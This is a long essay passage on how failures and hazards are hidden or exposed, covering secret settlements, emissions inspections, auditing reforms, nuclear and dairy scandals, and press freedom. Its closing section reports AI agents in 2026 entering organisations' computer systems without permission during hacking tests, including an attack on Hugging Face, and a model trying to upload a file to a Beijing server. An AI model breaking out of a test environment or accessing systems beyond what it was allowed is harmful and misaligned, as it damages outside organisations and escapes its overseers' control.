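The plaintiff and the company each gain $2 million from settling in secret, and the victims who never hear of the case lose $4 million. If the company could have fixed the flaw in advance for $5 million, the repair would have been worthwhile only if it expected settlements to be public. Daughety and Reinganum's *Secrecy and Safety* uses a fuller model and also finds that products are less safe on average when firms can settle in secret. Customers who realise this may buy less, so a firm might choose openness if it could prove cheaply that it was hiding nothing.

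In another model, Daughety and Reinganum (2002) found that companies with very different degrees of fault may agree to secret settlements, so other victims cannot infer from secrecy alone that a company is among the worst.

Plaintiffs don't seem to want secrecy for its own sake. Bachar (2025) presented 500 Americans with a hypothetical dispute over a dangerous product and another 500 with one over sexual harassment. People were more likely to accept a public settlement than a confidential one, but the amount of money also affected their choice. Real plaintiffs with medical bills may be more willing to accept confidentiality in exchange for money.

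### The case for confidentiality

Some secrets deserve protection. An injured person may not want her medical history in a public file, and a competitor should not be able to get a company's designs by reading a lawsuit. Companies also argue that unproven allegations can mislead the public. In Reuters' *Why Big Business Can Count on Courts to Keep its Deadly Secrets* (2019), Al Cortese, a retired lobbyist, maintains that a company's files remain private even when they are part of a court case.

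A stronger argument for secrecy is that it speeds up cases. A company will hand over documents with less of a fight if it expects them to stay confidential, and it may settle sooner and pay more if the plaintiff agrees to keep quiet. *Illuminating Secrecy* describes the free-market argument that the company values confidentiality and the plaintiff is glad to be paid for it. Plaintiffs' lawyers told Levine and Girion that they seldom oppose secrecy, because doing so would prolong the case and cost their clients more.

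Narrower secrecy could still protect most of these interests. Judges can black out a patient's name or a chemical formula and leave the crash tests visible. Protective orders and settlements can also allow people to send evidence of a danger to a regulator, as NHTSA recommended in 2016. The argument that secrecy speeds up settlements is harder to answer, because openness would probably delay payment to some victims. But the free-market case is based only on the interests of the people who sign the agreement, and leaves out anyone else who later drives the car.

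### When a lawsuit exposes a defect

A lawsuit over a dangerous product usually begins with an injury, and the damages have to be large enough to pay for the case. American injury lawyers typically work for a share of the award, often a third. If a case is worth $300,000, the lawyer can expect $100,000, which will not cover $150,000 of engineering tests. A lawyer could pay for the same tests in a case over a death worth $5 million, where a third is about $1.7 million. Diesel exhaust that slightly worsens thousands of people's asthma may give none of them a case worth bringing.

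The plaintiff must also refuse to settle until the experts finish. Suppose one injured plaintiff in ten can pay for a proper investigation and won't settle before it is done. The chance that somebody has exposed the defect is then 41 percent after five lawsuits and 65 percent after ten. If generous offers of hush money reduce the share of such plaintiffs to one in 20, the chance after ten lawsuits falls to 40 percent. On average, it would then take 20 deaths or serious injuries, rather than ten, to expose the defect.

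The Meltons, who had lost a daughter, had a lawyer willing to pay an engineer, and they had not settled when the engineer compared the switches. If they had accepted an early offer, GM's investigators might have spent several more years puzzling over two different switches with the same part number.

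## Does competition punish concealment or encourage it?

Volkswagen cheated because it could not build a clean diesel that enough Americans would buy, and Boeing played down MCAS while it was losing orders to Airbus. Competition gave both companies a reason to hide information before it may have given their rivals a reason to expose them.

### How cheating spreads

Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, argued that competition helps to spread misconduct that people often blame on greed. He assumed that business owners want to behave well but will give up less money to do so as their income falls. When one firm cuts its costs by cheating and lowers its price, honest owners earn less and become less willing to stay honest.

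Suppose a product costs 82 to make and 8 to test properly, and sells for 100. An honest firm earns 10 on each one. A rival that skips the tests can charge 92 and still earn 10. An honest firm that matches that price earns only 2. If more firms skip the tests and the price falls to 88, they earn 6 on each sale and the honest firm loses 2. Its owner can then skip the tests too, close the firm, or cover the losses from her savings.

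Shleifer's examples were child labour, corruption, executive pay, manipulated earnings and the commercial activities of universities. Of these, corruption is the closest to concealment. If an official demands a bribe for a permit that a firm is entitled to, the firm has a reason to complain. If the official instead takes a bribe to reduce the firm's taxes, both gain and neither will tell the police. The bribe also lowers the firm's costs, which puts pressure on its competitors to bribe officials too.

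Some economists expect markets to correct such behaviour in the long run, because customers will pay more for shoes made without child labour. Shleifer found this argument "not compelling" because most people want cheaper shoes now, and an honest manufacturer may go bankrupt before public opinion changes. He thought moral pressure worked better on firms with profits to spare, such as Nike, and he expected little from regulation where the state is weak.

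He was still optimistic about the long run because competition drives innovation and growth, and richer societies will pay more for ethical behaviour, both as customers and by funding law enforcement. He also thought that people's ideas of what is ethical improve as they grow richer. This may well be true over several generations, but it doesn't help someone who buys a defective car next year, and part of the improvement comes from the state.

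*The Morality of Markets* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 2023) disputes the claim that competition erodes morality. In its model, intense competition does not crowd out the ethics of suppliers who judge their actions by the consequences, but it may lower the standards of non-profits and of unusually ethical suppliers. Because the models disagree, evidence from real markets matters.

### Lenient inspectors in New York

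New York State requires regular emissions tests for cars and licenses private garages to do them. It also fixes the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere during the period studied. Garages therefore cannot attract customers by charging less, but they can by passing cars that should fail. The garage reads the results from the car's computer, and a mechanic can erase the stored fault codes shortly before the test.

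*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 of these vehicle tests, which 11,423 garages and other sites carried out between 2007 and 2010. A driver whose car failed was 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year. Losing that customer could cost the garage far more than a test fee, because a car such as a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee needed more than $2,200 of servicing and repairs a year.

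The researchers measured competition by counting the other test sites within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. The average site had 1.6. They then compared pass rates, allowing for each car's mileage, age, make and model, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. Each additional rival was associated with a pass rate about 0.09 percentage points higher. This effect is larger than it sounds because only 7 percent of cars failed. Bennett and colleagues estimated that one more rival led a garage to pass about one in every hundred cars that should have failed. If no site had had a rival within 0.2 miles, at least 39,000 more tests would have been failed.

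Garages in crowded districts might differ in other ways, so the researchers also looked at groups in which competition should matter more or less.

| Group | Change in pass rate for each extra rival, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Established sites | +0.07 |
| Sites in their first year | +0.29 |
| Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 | +0.25 |
| Cars from model year 2001 onwards | About zero |
| Luxury cars | No significant change |
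| Sites that test only their own organisation's vehicles | No increase |

The pattern fits deliberate leniency. A city police garage that tests only police cars has no customers to lose. Owners of luxury cars switch garages less often, so garages have less reason to please them. The rules made it easier to clear an older car's fault codes without the test detecting it. New garages needed to attract customers, but those with no rivals nearby were stricter than established ones. Bennett and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove competition caused the leniency, because garages choose where to open.

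Car owners wanted the false test result, and the people who breathed the exhaust were not the test sites' customers. As with Shleifer's tax bribe, neither the car owner nor the test site had a reason to report the cheating, so the state had to look for it. In 2010 state officials carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits of test sites, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109.

The study complicates the argument that markets expose failures better, because Bennett and colleagues suggest that local monopolies, or even state-run test stations, might test more strictly. But their data include no state-run stations serving the public, and state inspectors can also be lenient if they answer to the people they inspect, as happened with the Soviet nuclear inspectors.

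Some evidence suggests a similar effect among car makers. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study that combined real-world emissions with measures of competition, such as each manufacturer's market share and the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. The study linked fiercer competition to more cheating. But poor technology can also cause high emissions on the road, so high emissions are weaker evidence of deceit than a defeat device.

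### Paying the auditor differently in Gujarat

The New York garages depended on the people whose cars they tested. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat changed that relationship for auditors of industrial pollution, so it gives better evidence of what causes false reports.

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year to measure its pollution. An audit could cost as little as $200 to $300, often less than the measurements cost to take, which suggests that some auditors did not take them. The state had the formal power to ban dishonest auditors and close factories that broke the rules, but the regulator considered the audits so unreliable that it hardly used them.

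Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator for two years on a different system. Two industrial regions had 473 factories that had to hire private auditors. The researchers randomly assigned about half of these factories to the new system (233, according to 3ie, which helped fund the research), while the rest continued to hire their own auditors.

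The new system assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. The fee was high enough to cover proper measurements and leave a modest profit. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 percent of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a pollution reading as within the legal limit. Many of the invented readings were just below the limit, where they would presumably attract less suspicion than much lower ones. The new system cut these false reports by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent.

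Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread in readings between factories. The most polluting factories made the largest reductions, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for them. Concealment had made pollution worse, since factories that could hide their pollution had less reason to reduce it.

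Duflo and colleagues introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat measurements and accuracy bonuses together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. It also doesn't show that the same reforms would work as well elsewhere. But the auditors remained private businesses throughout, and they reported more honestly when they no longer needed to please the factory to get paid and someone was likely to check their work.

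Both sides of the argument about competition can be partly right, because garages and auditors compete to satisfy whoever chooses them. Competition may improve inspections if that customer wants to know the truth, but it is likely to make certificates easier to get if he only wants to pass.

### What exposure costs

Competition could still discourage concealment if customers and investors desert firms that get caught. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) covers all 585 companies that American authorities took action against for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. On average, the companies lost 38 percent of their market value when news of the misconduct came out. Fines and settlements averaged only $23.5 million per company.

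Part of the fall in a company's share price corrects the inflation caused by its false accounts. The researchers subtracted this correction and the expected legal penalties from the total loss, and attributed the rest to reputation. They estimated that for every dollar by which a company had inflated its value, it lost that dollar plus another $3.08, of which about 36 cents came from legal penalties and $2.71 from lost reputation.

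Lost reputation here means investors expect customers, suppliers and lenders to offer the company worse terms in future. The loss was larger for firms that relied more on implicit contracts, which are promises that depend on trust rather than a written agreement. The researchers calculated the loss by subtraction, so it may also include the effect of other bad news they did not measure. Still, the gap between the two figures is so large that a moderate error would not change the conclusion.

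By contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies that broke environmental laws lost only about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them. The study covered 478 violations between 1980 and 2000, with documented fines for 148, according to a summary of the same title by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and confirmed that the loss of reputation was statistically insignificant, and they found the same in more recent data.

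The likely explanation is that customers and investors punish firms that cheated them, or might cheat them next, but do much less when a firm harms someone else. A lender who learns that a company falsified its accounts will doubt its next accounts too. A customer who learns that a paint factory polluted a river may disapprove, but she has no reason to think the paint is any worse.

Reputational losses can greatly weaken a company's incentive to hide a flaw. Suppose a repair costs $100 million and courts would impose penalties of $150 million if the flaw came out. If the company faces only the legal penalties, hiding the flaw is cheaper on average when the chance of exposure is below about 67 percent. If damage to its reputation also costs it 7.5 times the legal penalty, exposure costs $1.275 billion in total, and hiding the flaw is cheaper on average only when the chance is below about 8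 percent.

That calculation applies a ratio from accounting fraud to a technical flaw, so the second threshold may be far too low. The two studies are also not fully comparable, because false accounts are lies by definition, while an environmental violation may be an accident or a breach of a permit that nobody tried to hide. Customers might punish a polluter more severely for a long deception than for a spill. Volkswagen's case can't show whether they would, because the company both deceived its buyers and polluted the air.

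If reputation does little to protect third parties, the size and reliability of legal penalties matter more. *Environmental Violations, Legal Penalties, and Reputation Costs* (Lott, Karpoff and Rankine, 1999), an earlier version of the environmental research, found that the penalties varied a great deal and were hard to predict. A manager who can't predict a fine even roughly can easily persuade himself that it will be small.

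### Do recalls frighten investors?

Dangerous products fall between false accounts and pollution, because the victims often include the company's own customers. Gregg Jarrell and Sam Peltzman studied drug and car recalls in *The Impact of Product Defect Recalls on the Wealth of Sellers* (1985) and found that shareholders lost much more than the direct cost of repairing or destroying the products. On this evidence, investors punish defects severely even without a large fine.

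The result for cars has not held up well. In 1988 George Hoffer, Stephen Pruitt and Robert Reilly re-examined the same recalls and found little evidence that the recalls significantly affected share prices. Car makers recall vehicles often, and many of the faults are minor, so a weak average reaction is not surprising. We can infer little from it about how investors would respond to a rare defect that had killed people.

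However strongly investors react to defects, they encourage honesty only if they punish a concealed defect more than one the company discloses itself. A company that finds a defect and promptly recalls the product has done what the public would want, but it gains nothing by coming forward if its shares fall as far as they would have after a journalist exposed the defect.

### What a rival stands to gain

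Jarrell and Peltzman also found that recalls hurt the shareholders of competing companies, who might have been expected to gain. Customers may conclude from a recall that the whole industry is less safe than they had thought.

The Volkswagen scandal is a clearer example of this shared reputation. In *Firms and Collective Reputation*, Rüdiger Bachmann and colleagues compared American car sales before and after the scandal and found that it cost other German manufacturers, including BMW and Mercedes-Benz, several billion dollars in sales. Some Volkswagen customers must have switched to them, but not enough to make up for the damage to the reputation of German cars. BMW lost sales even though it had done better in the road tests.

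A company may keep quiet about a rival's cheating because exposing it could also make the company's own buyers distrust the industry. Suppose, as an invented example, that exposure would drive away 100,000 of the cheat's customers and that 8 percent of them would switch to the company that exposed it. That company would gain 8,000 sales. If it normally sells 300,000 cars and loses 5 percent of its own buyers to distrust of the industry, it would also lose 15,000 sales, leaving it 7,000 worse off before paying for the tests or any lawsuit. A manufacturer from another country, or one that sold only electric cars, might lose fewer of its own buyers and gain sales overall.

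This may help explain why competitors and customers together uncovered less than 5 percent of the externally detected frauds that Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied. But rivals sometimes expose a fault, and two cases suggest when.

In October 2015 the British manufacturer Dyson alleged that Bosch and Siemens vacuum cleaners drew much more power in use than in the official energy test. European rules required the test to use an empty machine. Dyson said the motors sped up as the bag filled with dust, so the energy label overstated their efficiency in a normal home. The maker of the Bosch and Siemens machines denied cheating and said they followed the rules.

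Dyson had an obvious commercial motive, since its own vacuum cleaners had no bags. It had already challenged the European test in court, and in November 2018 judges struck down the labelling rules because testing an empty machine did not reflect normal use. The ruling removed a misleading label from the market, though it did not establish that Bosch or Siemens had cheated. Unlike Volkswagen's European rivals, Dyson could attack the test without drawing scrutiny to its own products.

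Nissan's exposure of Mitsubishi Motors is better evidence for the market, because Mitsubishi admitted the deception. The two companies competed, but Mitsubishi also built small cars that Nissan sold in Japan under its own name. While working on a replacement model, Nissan measured the cars' fuel economy and could not match Mitsubishi's figures. Nissan asked for an explanation, and in April 2016 Mitsubishi admitted manipulating the data for 625,000 cars, most of them sold by Nissan. Mitsubishi soon also admitted using improper test methods since 1991.

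Nissan was better placed than an ordinary rival to uncover the false figures, and had more reason to. Its engineers could repeat the tests, its supplier, Mitsubishi, had to answer its questions, and its own customers would blame it for the figures. It also profited in the end by buying a 34 percent stake in Mitsubishi after the scandal had driven down the share price. Even so, improper testing had gone on for 25 years in a highly competitive industry before Nissan, a customer as well as a rival, uncovered it.

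## Is it private ownership that exposes failures, or a free press, courts and regulators?

Nissan had a commercial reason to check Mitsubishi's figures, but regulators, reporters and Congress did more than any competitor or investor to expose Volkswagen, Theranos and Boeing. The Soviet Union had no private industry, but it also had no free press, independent courts, opposition parties or regulators separate from the industries they inspected. Comparing a Soviet ministry with an American company therefore doesn't separate the effect of private ownership from the effect of these other institutions.

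| | Open institutions | Closed institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Private owner | Volkswagen, Theranos, Boeing | Sanlu, a Chinese dairy company |
| State owner | American public power plants and water utilities | Soviet ministries before glasnost |

Chernobyl and Volkswagen are in opposite corners of this table. Comparing cases down a column shows the effect of ownership, and along a row, the effect of open institutions. Japan's largest power company and the American nuclear weapons plants don't fit neatly into any corner, because both operated in open societies but escaped some of the usual checks.

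### Public and private utilities

American governments own many water utilities, power plants and hospitals, which have to obey the same environmental laws as private ones. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared how well public and private facilities complied, using records of 3,102 power plants and 1,009 hospitals under the Clean Air Act from 2000 to 2011, and of 4,277 water utilities under the Safe Drinking Water Act from 2010 to 2013. The comparison allowed for each facility's size and recent record, the local population and economy, and differences between states and years. Government-owned facilities did worse on all four measures of compliance.

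| Measure | Extra violations under government ownership | Relative to the average |
|---|---|---|
| Any breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 1 percentage point | 9% more |
| High-priority breach of the Clean Air Act in a year | 1 percentage point | 20% more |
| Drinking-water health violations | 0.02 a year | 14% more |
| Drinking-water monitoring violations | 0.18 a year | 29% more |

The percentages make the gaps look larger than they are. A public water utility would commit one more health violation than a private one every 50 years, and one more monitoring violation every five or six years. When Konisky and Teodoro extended the air-pollution comparison to all types of facilities, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

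The monitoring violations are the most relevant to concealment. A utility commits one when it fails to take enough water samples, analyse them properly, report a violation quickly or tell the public about its water. Some of these failures are probably careless rather than deliberate, but they leave customers just as uninformed.

Regulators were also about 20 percent less likely to fine a public power plant or hospital that had broken the Clean Air Act than a private one. They were more lenient with public facilities on two other measures, but those differences could be due to chance. Konisky and Teodoro argue that a city has to win political support before it can raise the money for repairs, and that a fine on a city falls on the same public the regulator is meant to protect. A regulator can also threaten to close a private firm much more credibly than a public body such as the navy.

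This is evidence for private ownership, but not for market discipline. A private water utility is usually a local monopoly, so its customers can't switch to another supplier either. If Konisky and Teodoro are right, it behaves better largely because a regulator can penalise it effectively, and it would lose much of that advantage if the regulator were weak.

### Reactors under new owners

Around 2000, American utilities sold about half of the country's commercial nuclear reactors to independent power companies. Regulators had set the utilities' prices to cover the utilities' costs, while the buyers had to sell electricity at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the buyers would neglect safety to save money.

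*Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman 2014) compared the change in safety at the reactors that were sold with the change at the others over the same years. Safety improved after the sales, with fewer unplanned power changes, fires and serious enforcement actions at the sold reactors, and less radiation exposure for their workers. Other researchers had found that the sales raised output by 10 percentage points, so the improvement did not come from running the reactors less. Hausman warned that her estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

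Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods and found a much smaller effect on emergency shutdowns, which was not statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply. Together, the two papers support the view that the sales did not make reactors more dangerous, but give less support to the view that the sales made them safer. Most of the sellers were also investor-owned, so the study tests competition and market prices more than state ownership.

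Hausman reasons that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an owner who sells at the market price takes more care to avoid incidents that could lead to a long closure. She adds that this depends on a strong regulator that can shut down an unsafe plant. But an owner who wants to avoid a closure can also hide the fault that would cause it.

### TEPCO and its regulator

The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) hid such faults for years. It was publicly traded, and Japan had free newspapers and independent courts, although TEPCO faced almost no competition in its own region. In 1989 Kei Sugaoka, an inspector working for General Electric, found cracks in the steam dryer of the first reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. By his account, TEPCO had his team edit the cracks out of the inspection video.

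In 2000, after General Electric had laid him off, Sugaoka wrote to the Japanese government. Officials asked TEPCO about his allegations and revealed his identity to the company. The public learned of the allegations only in August 2002, when the regulator and TEPCO disclosed 29 suspected cases of falsified inspection or repair records at three plants. TEPCO's president and chairman resigned, and by April 2003 the company had shut all 17 of its reactors for checks.

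The regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. Reporters were free to print what Sugaoka knew and shareholders to sue over it, but neither group could look inside a reactor. Exposure depended on Sugaoka, an inspector who no longer had a job to lose, and he waited two years for a result.

The scandal did not make TEPCO fully open. In 2007 it admitted that workers at Fukushima Daiichi had lost control of a chain reaction in a shut-down reactor in 1978, and that it had kept this quiet for 29 years. In 2008 TEPCO's engineers calculated that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could strike the plant, which was prepared for waves of about six metres. TEPCO considered the calculation hypothetical and did not give it to the regulator until 7 March 2011, four days before a tsunami of roughly that height caused three reactors to melt down.

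### Secrets at American weapons plants

The American government owned the plants that made its nuclear weapons and hired private companies to run them. On the night of 2 December 1949, operators at Hanford, in Washington State, deliberately released radioactive gas to test instruments for detecting foreign nuclear plants. In this test, called the Green Run, they dissolved reactor fuel that had cooled for only 16 days instead of the usual 90 to 100, so less of its radioactive iodine had decayed. This account comes from ACHRE, a federal committee that investigated radiation experiments in the 1990s. *Nuclear Health and Safety* (1993), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, put the total release at almost 28,000 curies and found that the plant had intentionally relaxed some safety procedures.

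The Green Run was a deliberate experiment, but Hanford's routine production released far more. In 1986 reporters added up the official figures for 1944 to 1957 and got nearly a million curies of radioactive iodine, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Nagasaki bomb was the opening act of Hanford’s nuclear mission*. A later estimate for the years to 1992 was 740,000 curies.

The government classified its 1950 report on the Green Run, and people living downwind did not learn of the test for more than 36 years. On 27 February 1986, two months before Chernobyl exploded, the Department of Energy released 19,000 pages about Hanford, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Destructive Legacy of Plutonium Reprocessing*. Residents and journalists got more details about the Green Run through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request government records. The Spokesman-Review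 had to go to court for some of the most sensitive files.

Private contractors did nothing to shorten the delay. DuPont and General Electric, which ran Hanford in turn, kept its secrets as well as a ministry would have. When residents later sued, the companies did not dispute the releases, according to Archives West's *Roy Haber Hanford Nuclear Reservation Downwinders Case Collection, 1942-1997*. They argued that the government had been in charge of safety and that nobody could definitively link the iodine to particular cancers.

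Other weapons plants had similar secrets. Managers at the uranium plant in Fernald, Ohio, had known since 1981 that nearby wells were contaminated, but neighbours found out only after the plant disclosed a leak of uranium dust in late 1984. The neighbours sued the contractor and settled in 1989 for $78 million, which the government agreed to pay. At Rocky Flats, near Denver, an outside chemist, Edward Martell, tested the soil beyond the fence after a fire in 1969 and found plutonium. The authorities then conceded that drums of contaminated oil had leaked at the plant for years. In June 1989 federal police and environmental officials raided the plant, and in 1992 its contractor, Rockwell, pleaded guilty to environmental crimes and paid $18.5 million.

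The American government kept the Green Run secret for longer than Soviet officials denied the much larger explosion at Kyshtym. Elections, courts and newspapers could do little while the evidence was legally secret, but they mattered a great deal once documents became available. Within three years of the release of the Hanford documents, safety concerns had closed nearly every major American nuclear weapons plant, according to the Arms Control Association. Soviet police would probably not have raided a plutonium plant over its waste disposal, as the FBI did at Rocky Flats in 1989.

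### Sanlu's milk

Sanlu was China's largest seller of infant formula. It competed with dozens of other companies, and Fonterra, a New Zealand dairy cooperative, owned 43 percent of it. Some of its suppliers watered down their milk and added melamine, an industrial chemical that causes kidney stones. Quality tests estimated protein by measuring nitrogen, and melamine contains a lot of nitrogen, so the diluted milk passed.

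Parents had been complaining since December 2007. On 1 August 2008 Sanlu received laboratory results that confirmed melamine in its products. It told its board, which included Fonterra's representatives, and the city government of Shijiazhuang, where it was based. The Beijing Olympics were to open a week later, and propaganda officials had ordered newspapers to avoid stories about food safety. Sanlu asked the city to help manage the press while the company quietly withdrew its products. The city did not tell its superiors for more than a month.

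An editor at *Southern Weekend*, a newspaper known for its investigations, later wrote that his reporters had heard of sick babies in July but could not publish. Fonterra urged a public recall but did not warn the public itself. It told New Zealand's government, which alerted Beijing in early September. On 11 September a Shanghai newspaper, the *Oriental Morning Post*, named Sanlu as the maker of the powder, and the company announced a recall that evening. About 300,000 children fell ill and six died.

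Sanlu had private shareholders, competitors and millions of customers who would have switched brands immediately if they had known its products contained melamine. Competitors had little reason to tell them, since 21 other companies were also selling products with melamine in them, as inspectors soon found. Fonterra, a Sanlu shareholder, knew of the contamination for nearly six weeks before it became public, and stood to lose its whole investment if the news came out, as eventually happened. Afterwards, Chinese courts turned away most of the parents who tried to sue, and one father who organised other parents went to prison.

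### Openness without private owners

In the Soviet Union, greater press freedom came before mass privatisation. Mikhail Gorbachev's policy of glasnost, or openness, loosened control of the press in stages from 1986, and a 1990 law formally abolished censorship. The state still owned almost all industry, and Russia did not begin mass privatisation until 1992.

Newspapers and magazines began to report accidents that the state had hidden for decades. In April 1986 *Izvestia* revealed that Valentin Bondarenko, a trainee cosmonaut, had burned to death in an oxygen-filled chamber in 1961. In 1989 the magazine *Ogonyok* described how a missile exploded on its launch pad at Baikonur in 1960 and killed dozens of people, including the commander of the country's rocket forces. The government had said he died in a plane crash. Officials also confirmed the Kyshtym explosion in 1989.

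Information about Chernobyl came more slowly. Shlyakhter and Wilson write that Soviet experts at the 1986 meeting in Vienna told foreign colleagues to expect a detailed report on radiation exposures within six months. A less detailed one appeared after a year, and little more came out until March 1989. Nuclear physicists at Belorussia's university could not publish their own measurements until 1990. In 1991 Shteynberg's commission, a state body, blamed the reactor's state designers. By then, public protests had helped stop construction of several nuclear plants, including one in Crimea.

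No short seller, private competitor or shareholder took part in any of this. Glasnost therefore shows that journalists, scientists and protesters can expose a state industry's failures even when no private owners are involved. It is unclear whether they can do so for long, because the Soviet leaders who allowed it could also have stopped it, and the state collapsed before anyone could find out whether they would. These leaders allowed more openness about old accidents than about current military secrets, and Soviet officials never admitted the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak.

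### When a local newspaper closes

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines what happens when the press weakens but ownership stays the same. It covers 33 closures of American daily newspapers between 2003 and 2015, which affected 1,357 factories, shops and other facilities of listed companies. For the three years before and after each closure, the study compares these facilities' penalties for breaking federal rules with those of facilities in places that kept their newspapers.

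After a newspaper closed, local facilities committed 1.1 percent more violations and paid 15.2 percent more in penalties. The effect was concentrated in counties with only one newspaper and among companies the local press had covered most. Factories also released more toxic chemicals.

A failing local economy might both close a newspaper and lead companies to cut corners. To account for this possibility, Heese and colleagues used the spread of Craigslist, a website whose cheap classified advertisements took revenue from newspapers but had no obvious effect on factory safety. Newspaper closures linked to Craigslist's arrival also led to more violations.

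The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Most facilities paid no penalty in most years, so the researchers added one dollar to every total before taking logarithms, and the resulting percentages depend on the unit of money. The study also counts only violations that regulators detected. If newspapers help regulators find misconduct, closures should reduce the number detected, so the true increase in misconduct may be larger.

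The newspapers in the study were private businesses, and competition from another private business helped to close some of them. Markets can therefore weaken a channel for exposing failures as well as create one. Local papers also got about 60 percent of their revenue from advertising. Earlier research had found that they wrote too favourably about local advertisers, but they evidently still kept some companies in check.

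### How long the secrets lasted

| Failure or hazard | Became public | Time to exposure | Serious harm first? | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baikonur explosion, 1960 | 1989, in the Soviet press | 28 years | Yes | A Soviet magazine under glasnost |
| Green Run at Hanford, 1949 | 1986 | 36 years | Disputed | Public pressure and information requests |
| TEPCO's cracked steam dryer, 1989 | August 2002 | 13 years | No | A contractor's former inspector |
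| Sanlu's melamine, confirmed August 2008 | September 2008 | 6 weeks | Yes | A foreign government and a local newspaper |

Sanlu's six-week delay is hard to compare with Hanford's 36 years, because contaminated milk puts many people in hospital within months, while nobody can see or smell radioactive iodine. The longest delays came where the state could make it a crime to reveal the evidence. TEPCO had no such power, but a cooperative contractor and a regulator that did little to investigate helped it keep its secret for 13 years.

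### Does a free press need private property?

A defender of markets can reply that newspapers and courts are independent only where the state does not own everything. The economist Milton Friedman made this argument in *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962). He wrote that a critic of a socialist government has to earn a living from that government, buy paper from its factories and rent a hall from its officials, whereas a critic in a market economy needs only one rich backer or enough paying readers. He added that the publicly owned BBC had kept Winston Churchill off British radio for much of the 1930s.

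There is some evidence for Friedman's account. In *Who Owns the Media?* (2003), Simeon Djankov and colleagues compared 97 countries and found that the press was less free where the state owned more of it. This doesn't prove that state ownership makes the press less free, because governments that already want to control the news may be the ones that buy newspapers. But the Soviet record before 1986 fits Friedman's account well, and glasnost lasted too few years to refute it.

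The Sanlu case shows that private ownership is not enough to expose failures, since China had private businesses and its government still silenced reporters. Friedman's argument is about who owns newspapers and employs their readers, and it does not require every power station to be privately owned. American cities own water utilities, and private newspapers can investigate them. A country could therefore accept Friedman's case for a large private sector and still run its reactors publicly.

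An organisation finds it harder to hide a failure when people outside its control can reach the evidence, publish it safely and force a response. Private ownership makes this easier because it separates the company that owns a plant from the officials who inspect it, and because private money funds newspapers and lawyers that do not depend on the state. Governments can also appoint separate inspectors for their own industries, but Konisky and Teodoro's results suggest that those inspectors will be gentler with a public plant than with a private one.

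## How have failures at AI companies come to light so far?

AI companies log nearly everything their models do during a test, so evidence of a failure may exist from the moment it happens. In 2026 such logs recorded models from OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, entering other organisations' computer systems without permission. The models were working as agents, which carry out a task in many steps without a person approving each one. Most were taking tests of hacking skill that should have kept them off the internet. Outsiders could not read the logs, and nobody inside the companies read the relevant ones for weeks or months.

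### Who knew, and when

| Incident | When it happened | Company learned | Victim learned | Public learned | Channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 9–13 July | 20 July | By 16 July, on its own | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | The victim, then OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent enters Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September, by email | 23 September | Australia's prime minister |
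| Three Anthropic models enter three organisations' systems | From April | 24 July | 27 July (Anthropic could reach only two of the three) | 30 July | Anthropic |
| A fourth Anthropic model enters another organisation's system | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | Anthropic |

Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, disclosed the July attack on its systems before OpenAI knew of its own part in it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion and that the company was still checking whether customers' data was affected. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still attributed the attack to an unidentified agent framework. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents that day, according to its August technical report, and announced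 this on 21 July.

The other discoveries followed from that one. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that the company began searching its own records on 23 July because of OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI found the Australian breach in a similar review of its past runs. All of these discoveries therefore depended on one victim that was watching its systems closely. The two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing, and there is no sign that Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, had either.

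Google confirmed unauthorised activity by its agents after a Wall Street Journal report, and Meta addressed the subject in a statement in August. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported an incident that occurred during its own testing of an Anthropic model.

A rival publicised at least one failure. Cohere, a Canadian company that sells competing models, said in October that a model from China's Alibaba had tried to upload a file to a server in Beijing during a closed test, according to The Vanguard USA. Cohere could test Alibaba's model, as a car maker can test a competitor's car, but no rival could have tested the unreleased OpenAI model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

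### Undiscovered or concealed?

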